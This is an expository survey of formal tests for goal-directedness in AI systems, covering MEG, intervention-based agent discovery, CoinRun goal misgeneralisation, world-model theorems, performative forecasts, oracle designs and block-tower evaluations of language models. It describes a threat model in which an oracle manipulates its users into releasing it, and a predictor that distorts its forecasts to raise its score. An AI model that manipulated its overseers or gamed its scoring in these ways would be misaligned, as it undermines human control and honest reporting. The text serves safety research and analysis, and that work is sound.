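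MEG also measures prediction only in the situations that the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. Systems that work very differently can also get the same score. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two tic-tac-toe players, one of which searches ahead for the best move while the other looks up the same moves in a table. They play identically, so they get the same score. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, while the one with the table loses to almost anyone.

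## Does a system with a goal adapt when its circumstances change?

Changing the rules of tic-tac-toe reveals a difference between two players that made identical moves under the old rules. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition also works for systems with only two possible actions. Methods based on compression work poorly for these systems because the policy is already too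 short for a goal to compress it.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and a clockwork mouse that can only go right both go right every time.

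To tell them apart, we need two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* record what happens in one run: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it ends up in (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter hands the mouse the cheese in a single run, that changes U but not its mechanism, and the mouse can't adapt. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, that changes the mechanism of U, and the mouse can learn about the change over many runs.

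The test then has four steps:

1. Vary one variable while holding all the others fixed, and check which variables respond. If the chance of the cheese being on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, choosing left becomes the better option and the mouse's decision rule changes. The rule also changes if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.
2. Check whether the mouse responds to each variable for its own sake, by cutting that variable's effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut and the response remains.
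3. Cut the effects of the mouse's choice. If its position no longer depends on the direction it chooses, it has no reason to respond to the cheese, and its decision rule should stop changing.
4. If a response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3, label the responding variable a decision and the variable it responds to a utility.

The test labels D as a decision and U as its utility for the living mouse. It finds no decision or utility for the clockwork mouse, because that mouse never changes its rule.

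### What the test needs

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must choose optimally after every change and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. Experimenters must be able to give each mechanism any form. Another assumption rules out agents that share a utility, so if a human and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. The procedure can find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may then also report some that don't exist.

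Someone also has to choose the variables and know how to measure and set each one. If we left U out of the mouse example, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility. Choosing target variables for MEG raises a similar problem.

The test gives a yes or no for each variable and doesn't measure how goal-directed the system is. A "no" can easily mislead. If the chance of the cheese being on the right falls only to 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to change its choice. A mouse might also fail to change because it had no way to learn what happened. The experimenter therefore has to change the circumstances enough to alter which action is best, and give the system a way to find out.

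The test can still reveal dependencies that an ordinary diagram does not show. Earlier work proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the model, and the recommender would adapt its policy. They interpret this as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way.

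### The trained system or its training

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

Likewise, once a neural network's training ends and its weights are frozen, its policy usually stays the same when its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy. They suggest that tests for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system.

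This definition would classify many tools as parts of agents, since a plumber who cuts a rock to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe. A system with frozen weights can still respond to new information. When an airline cancels a flight, the travel-booking program's code stays the same, but the program reads the cancellation and books a train. We can describe this as an adaptation or as a fixed policy with a rule for cancellations, and we can't tell from the definition alone which description to use.

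### The coin that moved

The goal of the training process can also differ from the goal of the system it produces. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

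When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right" lead to the same behaviour, so nobody could work out which goal the agent had from a score such as MEG calculated on those levels.

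The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. The critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

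The training process, however, did respond to the coin's placement. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. If we applied Kenton's test to the training process, we would conclude that its goal was the coin. That would be right about the process, but it would lead us to mispredict the agent trained with the coin always at the end.

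That agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE generalised to the correct goal when it kept learning after training, in the levels with moved coins and without any information about rewards.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent trained in levels where keys were scarce, and received rewards only for opening chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

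A system that does badly in new circumstances may still be pursuing a goal, or it may have stopped pursuing any. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to tell these cases apart. In a small gridworld, they considered one policy that went to where the goal used to be and another that got stuck when its starting point moved. The comparison gave the first policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second 0.07. The researchers had to move the goal or the starting point to distinguish the policies, because both looked goal-directed in the original maze. They also warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

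These experiments involved networks trained on simple games, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen without showing how common it is elsewhere.

### What a system must know in order to adapt

A mouse can respond correctly to slippery ice only if it has learned something about how the ice affects its movements. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general version of this. They consider a system that makes one decision and is told how its environment has changed, so it doesn't need retraining. It has to satisfy a regret bound,

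E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

for every change σ in a large set. Here π_σ is the system's policy after the change, π*_σ is the best possible one, and δ is the most expected utility the system may lose. The set includes changes to any variable in the environment, and lotteries over such changes.

The theorem is that such a system's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes. The error in the model's probabilities is zero if the system is optimal and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The model may leave out weak causal links when δ is above zero.

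The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the system's decision changes. Suppose a system can bet one euro at even odds that it will rain, and we want to know the probability p that it rains after someone seeds the clouds. We tell the system that someone will seed the clouds with probability r and otherwise prevent rain. The bet then has an expected value of 2pr − 1 euros. An optimal system starts to bet once r exceeds 1/(2p), so if it starts at r = 0.625, p must be 0.8. If the system's choice can be up to 5 cents worse than the best choice in expectation, we can only infer from the same switch that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. We can then repeat the procedure without cloud seeding to find out whether seeding causes rain.

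The theorem doesn't hold in some finely tuned environments, and it requires that different circumstances sometimes call for different decisions. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment the utility depends on, just as the rain bet doesn't affect the weather. The theorem therefore covers classification but not tasks like moving through a maze, where each action changes the system's situation. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such tasks, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequential decisions.

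### Extracting a model from a robot's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied systems that adapt to new goals while the environment stays the same. The system receives a goal as an input, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and chooses actions. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps it requires in sequence, and goals can also offer alternatives. The system must satisfy

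P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(success)

for all goals up to depth n. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the system has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The environment has finitely many states, all of which the system can observe, and its probabilities don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out the traps that prevent general regret bounds for AIXI. The system must also be deterministic.

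Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and we want to recover this number from the robot's choices. The procedure is:

1. Give the robot a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times.
2. Observe which arm it raises first, which shows which goal it is pursuing.
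3. Increase k from 0 and repeat until the robot switches from the right arm to the left.
4. Subtract one half from the value of k at the switch and divide by 50.

An optimal robot switches at k = 35, which gives an estimate of 34.5/50 = 0.69. Doing the same for every state, action and result recovers a complete model of how the environment responds to actions. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the robot's policy, the theorem guarantees that

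|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 50 pushes correspond to a depth of 101, because each push takes two steps and there is one initial step. With δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.07. A robot with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does so for goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the robot may have learned almost nothing about that door.

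Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents had explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment tested whether the procedure could recover an existing model, not whether networks trained without a model develop one.

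Papers from 2026 relax several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that it also holds for systems with less general abilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on worst-case regret with one on average regret across tasks, again using choices between bets to reveal predictions. When a system can't see its whole environment, low average regret also requires a memory that works like a set of beliefs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers systems that aren't told their task and can rely only on their own experience, so their knowledge of the world has to be in their memory.

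### Why a good predictor need not be an agent

These theorems show that a sufficiently general and competent agent contains a predictor, meaning that someone could calculate accurate predictions from its policy. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that the agent uses those predictions to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says the term "world model" is still ambiguous and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one.

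The theorems apply only to general agents, so they don't cover a program that pursues a single fixed goal in one environment. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which is optimal only for goals about the next state need not contain any information about the probabilities. For example, to open a door in one push, a robot has to know which arm is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

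The 2025 theorem also does not show that a system has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goal and the system has to be good at achieving whichever one it is given. A machine that carries out any instruction and does nothing between instructions could meet this condition, although many people would call it a tool.

The converse of the theorems is false, because a system can contain an accurate causal model without being an agent. Someone could use a table of how every door in a building responds to every push to predict what would happen to a robot following any given plan, but the table doesn't choose a plan. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables. To turn the table into an agent, someone would still have to add a utility function, a procedure for finding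 good plans, and a robot to carry them out.

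## Does a pure predictor pass these tests?

Unlike a table of how doors respond to pushes, a forecaster chooses what to announce, and its developers selected it for choosing accurately, so the tests might find a goal in it. Two small examples show the result of each test. Their calculations are new applications of the published definitions, not results from the papers that proposed the tests.

### A forecast that cannot affect the weather

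Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and an instrument indicates tomorrow's weather correctly 90 per cent of the time. The forecaster reads the instrument and announces whichever weather is more likely. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. To calculate it, we treat the announcement as a decision and try two utility functions.

The first gives 1 for a correct announcement and 0 for a wrong one. Repeating the instrument's reading is right 90 per cent of the time and contradicting it 10 per cent, so repeating it is the only optimal policy. The forecaster therefore gets the maximum score for two options, ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Its wrong forecasts don't lower the score, because no policy with the same instrument could avoid them.

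The second utility function gives 1 for rain. It rains half the time whatever the forecaster announces, so the score is zero.

The forecaster is thus as goal-directed towards accuracy as the mouse that never misses its cheese. Its score is even higher, at ln 11 = 2.40, if it announces probabilities in steps of 10 per cent and its utility is minus the squared error, because one of the eleven possible announcements is then best for each reading.

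### A forecast that causes a bank run

Now suppose a forecaster announces whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the announcement. A run happens with probability 0.9 if the forecaster predicts one and 0.1 if it doesn't. This forecaster always announces a run.

Either announcement is right 90 per cent of the time, so every policy is equally accurate. We therefore can't predict which announcement the forecaster will make by assuming that it is trying to be accurate, and its MEG for accuracy is zero. But always announcing a run is the single best policy for causing runs, so the forecaster's MEG for causing runs is 0.69. The weather forecaster's scores are the reverse, although both systems are right equally often.

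When two forecasts are equally accurate, something other than accuracy must determine which one the system announces. That could be a desire to ruin the bank or a line of code that picks the first option on a list. The MEG score is the same in both cases, because always making the same announcement, with the same effect, perfectly fits the goal of causing that effect. A forecaster that always announced "no run" would also score 0.69 for the run, because MEG gives consistently preventing an outcome the same score as consistently causing it. Only a forecaster that chose at random would score zero.

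The score reflects a real effect, since the arbitrary line of code makes a run nine times as likely. But this does not imply that the system would look for other ways to cause a run.

Exact ties are rare, and a forecaster that maximises accuracy announces whichever forecast is more likely to come true. If a forecast of "no run" would come true 95 per cent of the time, and a forecast of a run less often, the forecaster always announces "no run" and prevents most runs. If the forecast of a run were the more accurate one, the same forecaster would cause runs.

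### Why a good predictor should score high on ADAM

ADAM takes the length of the shortest program that serves a goal as well as the system does, then subtracts the combined length of the goal and a set of beliefs. The weather forecaster scores about zero because a very short program, "repeat the instrument's reading", does as well as it does.

An excellent general predictor should do much better, since accuracy is a simple utility function. "Minimise the average squared error" takes perhaps a few hundred bits to state. We can choose a Solomonoff prior for the beliefs, over data that don't depend on the forecasts. The best policy for this goal and these beliefs is Solomonoff's predictor. No computable program should predict quite as well, so the score of Solomonoff's predictor should be infinite, like AIXI's.

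A practical predictor would score lower for two reasons. The first is that stored facts add little to its score. If a forecaster contains a million bits about the climate of Lisbon, they improve its expected accuracy only under beliefs that make such a climate likely, and those beliefs take about as many bits to state. A predictor's ADAM score therefore depends mainly on what it can work out, not what it has memorised. The second is the short-optimiser objection, which applies here as it does to a chess program, because a short program could approximate Solomonoff's predictor by brute force.

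A high score also wouldn't show whether a predictor would start a bank run to improve its accuracy. Predictors could score high whether or not their beliefs include the possibility that forecasts change events, but only those whose beliefs include it would start a run. For them, the best policy for the same utility function sometimes chooses a forecast for its effects.

### Frozen forecasters and forecasters in training

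Kenton's test is whether a system's policy changes when its actions have different effects. Suppose a fault makes the weather instrument wrong 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster with frozen weights keeps repeating the readings, so by this test it has no decision and no utility.

If the developers retrain the forecaster every week, it learns to announce the opposite of the reading. It also adapts to changes in the climate. If it starts to rain on 95 per cent of days and the instrument works normally, rain has a 68 per cent probability even after a dry reading, so the forecaster learns to announce rain every day. This response would disappear if the weather no longer affected the forecaster's score, so the test labels the score as the utility, rather than the weather, and the announcement as the decision. The test therefore counts the forecaster together with its training as an agent, but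 not the frozen forecaster alone.

In the bank example, we can reverse the effects of the two forecasts. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the forecaster predicts a run, so that a run has probability 0.1 after that forecast and 0.9 after a forecast of "no run". Each forecast is now right only 10 per cent of the time, so accuracy still gives no reason to prefer either. A system that was trying to cause runs and knew about the change would switch to "no run", while a system that picks the first option on a list would not switch.

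MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG across changed circumstances like these, but leave this for future work. If the old and new circumstances are equally common and the forecaster can tell which it is in, a forecaster that always announces a run scores zero for causing runs, because it causes them only half the time. A system that changed its announcement with the circumstances so as to keep causing runs would still score 0.69.

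Two forecasters can both be trained for accuracy and behave differently, depending on the training method. Suppose a forecaster tries both announcements and its developers reinforce whichever scores better. If runs after "no run" become rarer, it learns to make that announcement. Suppose instead that the developers refit it each week to the latest outcomes, as if its forecasts had no effect on them. If it announces a run and runs follow 90 per cent of the time, it keeps announcing them. It gets no data on what would follow "no run", so it doesn't respond when runs after that announcement become rarer.

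It is more useful to ask which outcomes a predictor is directed at than whether it has a goal, because MEG and ADAM can both find the goal of accuracy in a good predictor, and the intervention test finds it in the training process. A forecaster directed only at the match between its forecasts and the weather has no reason to influence anything else. But if a predictor's forecasts can change the events they predict, being directed at accuracy can also mean being directed at those events.

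### Scoring forecasts that change the event

*Performative prediction* is the usual name for a forecast that changes the event it is about. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can predict social events at all, given that people react to predictions. In 1954, economists proved that under fairly general conditions, at least one forecast remains correct after it is published.

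There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a bank run. The actual probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate given its own influence on the outcome, so that f(p) = p. Here the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues treat reporting a fixed point as the standard of honesty, because the forecaster still believes the forecast after making it.

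A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which nobody can expect to do better than by reporting their true beliefs. The squared penalty is an example, but the guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect events. Applying the penalty to the newspaper's formula gives:

| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
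| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This is false, but announcing it raises the probability of a run to 94.6 per cent, and near-certain events are easier to predict. The AI would exaggerate the danger and make a run far more likely than announcing the lowest fixed point would.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range. The error can be large even when the forecast influences events only weakly. Under the squared penalty, if moving the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the actual probability by 2, the best-scoring forecast can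 be off by as much as 10 points.

One response is to design a better scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes become extremely uneven. A forecaster might lose millions for an error near 67 per cent and only cents for the same error near 50 per cent. These rules can still favour one fixed point over another. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends the impossibility to forecasts that affect events in any way. One of the workarounds it proposes scores a forecast by an unbiased estimate of how far it diverges from the observed outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing the incentive by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum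 game.

Developers can also change the training instead of the score. They can find the best forecast for a fixed distribution of outcomes, publish it, observe the new outcomes and repeat, as in the weekly refitting from the previous example. Oesterheld and colleagues report that such procedures lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, without optimising which one they reach. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a system design on the related requirement that training never reward a forecast for its consequences.

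In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 50 per cent leads to an actual probability of 47.6 per cent, which becomes the next forecast, and the sequence falls towards 10 per cent. A first forecast of 70 per cent leads to 71.8 per cent, and the sequence rises towards 90 per cent. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on the forecast at the start of training. This process seems safer because nothing in it is trying to cause a run, but the depositors may be no better off.

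### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would manipulate the oracle's users into releasing it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under this assumption, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

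Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it.
2. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
3. If the random event erases the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

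The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating readers gains it nothing. Its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody saw the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the model that the system uses for planning.

The drawback is that people get a forecast for a world in which they didn't read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for the erased forecasts but not for the ones people read. For example, a company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct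 even after people read it.

The design also needs questions whose answers an automatic system can check. For example, the oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. The design also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

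For other questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. Its users read the answers before scoring them, so it can still score higher by choosing a self-fulfilling answer. They therefore advise against asking it about unlikely events that an answer could make likely.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual approach assumes nobody reads the oracle's answer, when anyone who asks a question intends to read it. People consult oracles to act differently, and he sees no need to prevent that. He worries that an oracle with several self-fulfilling answers has to choose between them, and that a capable system might learn to use that choice. If a start-up would have a 10 per cent chance of success after the oracle announced 10 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance after it announced 90 per cent, then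 the oracle's choice of forecast helps to decide the company's future.

He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. The answer is the smallest set C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if the reader acts on C′, a part of the set. However the reader narrows the answer down, the result is still in C, and C contains nothing that no reading would bring about. To build the set, the oracle starts with the probability of the event if it gives no answer, adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, and continues in the same way. Heitzig proved that exactly one smallest set exists. In simple cases it becomes a range from the no-answer value to the self-fulfilling value that the process approaches. For the company above, the same construction would presumably give a range from 6 to 10.5.

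The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the smallest set can omit self-fulfilling answers that the process never reaches, such as the start-up's 90 per cent. Heitzig offers a variant that includes them. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to every possible set, and a scoring rule that rewards honest reports of sets is hard to design.

### Predictors that imitate agents

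Unlike weather data, much of the text that language models learn to predict comes from people with goals. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) take up the view that a language model is a *simulator*, which can simulate many different agents. On this view, the model at any moment simulates a weighted mixture of all the agents who might have produced the text so far.

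A predictor of a chess grandmaster's moves starts to act once someone uses its outputs, like the network that predicts how drivers steer. The chess predictor's outputs are directed at matching the grandmaster during training but at winning during a game, so the outcomes a predictor is directed at can depend on how people use its predictions.

Simulated agents can be much worse than the agents they imitate, even when the predictor is perfect. Douglas and colleagues give two reasons. The first, called *auto-suggestive delusion*, is that a predictor treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose an expert trader knows whether a stock will rise, and always buys or sells correctly. The predictor sees the trades but not the expert's information, so it learns that every trade makes a profit. When it trades by itself, it buys or sells at random and expects a profit each time, but is right only half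 the time. Similarly, a language model that guesses the name of a paper's author may treat its own guess as evidence and become more confident in it.

The second reason, *predictor-policy incoherence*, is that the predictor expects its later choices to be as bad as those in its training data. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, they win a quarter of the time after a first diamond and half the time after a first heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. When asked for the first move of a winning game, the predictor therefore chooses a heart with probability 2/3. After a diamond, it would have chosen two more diamonds and won, but it chooses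 its first move as if its later moves would be random.

Training the predictor on its own games can fix both problems, but more data of the same kind can't, because the predictions are already correct for the players in the data. In the card game, suppose the developers keep only the games that the simulated player wins, retrain on those and repeat. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that this procedure converges on an optimal policy in any finite environment of this type, provided the original data include every possible action.

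They also tested the two problems on small neural networks:

- In a padlock game, a network learned from experts who knew a secret code that it couldn't see. Retraining on its own attempts reduced a measure of its delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. It opened the lock about as often as before (17 per cent of the time, compared with 16), so retraining mainly corrected its expectations.
- In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, a network trained on every possible game averaged 0.57 when it moved first. When the researchers asked it for moves from games that it would win, the average rose to 0.71, and after two rounds of retraining it reached 0.83.

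These games are tiny compared with the tasks language models do, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale models to later work. But many of the methods that turn a language model into an assistant also train it on its own outputs. If the result also holds for language models, these methods make the model better at reaching goals partly by removing errors that come from imitating someone else.

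## What do the tests show about today's language models?

Language models are hard to classify because they resemble different kinds of system at different stages of development. The network first learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement, rewarding results such as code that passes its tests. Finally, they run it in a loop with tools, where a program carries out each command the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next one. The model is much like the weather forecaster after the first stage and much like the travel-booking program after the last.

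### What each stage should change

During the first stage, the training text already exists, so the model's outputs can't change it. As with the weather forecaster, Kenton's intervention test would label the accuracy score as the utility of the training process.

After reinforcement learning, the intervention test would also classify the code's test results as a utility, because training would produce a different model if developers changed which tests the code has to pass. Reinforcement learning should also raise MEG for passing those tests, though not from zero, because a model that imitates competent programmers already passes more tests than random output would.

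Adding the loop leaves the weights unchanged, so a method that examines only the weights would miss it. But with the loop, the model's commands change files and bookings, which an observer can use as target variables for MEG, and the system can try something else when a command fails. The loop itself would barely change the ADAM score, because a policy's score can't exceed its description length and a few lines of code add little to that length.

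These conclusions follow from the definitions, not from measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also place the important change at the second stage, describing a language model before reinforcement learning as a system that moves from state to state but doesn't optimise anything. They argue for this but don't test it, since all the language models in their experiments were reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering.

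### Effort on an assigned goal

MEG isn't informative when an observer scores a model on the text it writes, so a useful test needs some outcome outside the text. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, used towers of simulated blocks. A model that builds a poor tower may lack the ability to build a better one, or it may have the ability and not use it. The score is meant to isolate the second case:

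GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. Choosing at random gives an average height of 16 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm but averages only 16.9, it scores 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. If it averages 17.8, it scores 1, although a perfect builder would reach 18.

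The hard part is to find out what full use of a model's abilities would achieve. For this task, Everitt and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Ask the model to find the height of a single block, using an instrument with random errors of about 10 per cent, and record how far off its estimates are.
2. Add errors drawn from that record to the true heights of all the blocks in the tower task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
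4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in 10,000 simulations and take the average.

In a second task, the model received the block heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The fourth combined the other three, so the model started without the heights. Each task used three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs for each number.

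Most of the eight models fell short of a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. The models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. This matters because measuring a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block once each puts them in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time, while averaging nine readings of each reduces that to about 1 per cent. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each and built a poor tower.

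The score did not simply track ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out a supplied building plan almost perfectly, but they scored lower because they did no better than other models when they also had to devise the plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects some general property of a model.

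Long conversations can make models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level its measuring ability allowed.

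A low score could mean that a model pursues its assigned goal weakly, or that it also has other goals. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model were equally careless on both, the estimate of its ability would be too low and the model would look fully goal-directed.

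A high score doesn't distinguish an agent from a tool either. A pocket calculator would score 1, because it adds a column of figures exactly as well as its ability to add two figures would predict. The score measures how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone gives it. That helps predict the system's performance but doesn't show whether it has any goal of its own.

These results are from March and April 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. More recent experiments have mainly used reasoning models.

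### An early attempt to read goals from activations

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They extended the classifiers they had tested in small decision problems. They started from the idea that a *sparse* reward, which arrives in only a few situations, favours policies that look far ahead, while a *dense* reward guides every step. On this view, the training signal for predicting text is very dense, because training corrects the model on every token. They speculate that developers could use dense training to build a capable model that isn't goal-directed.

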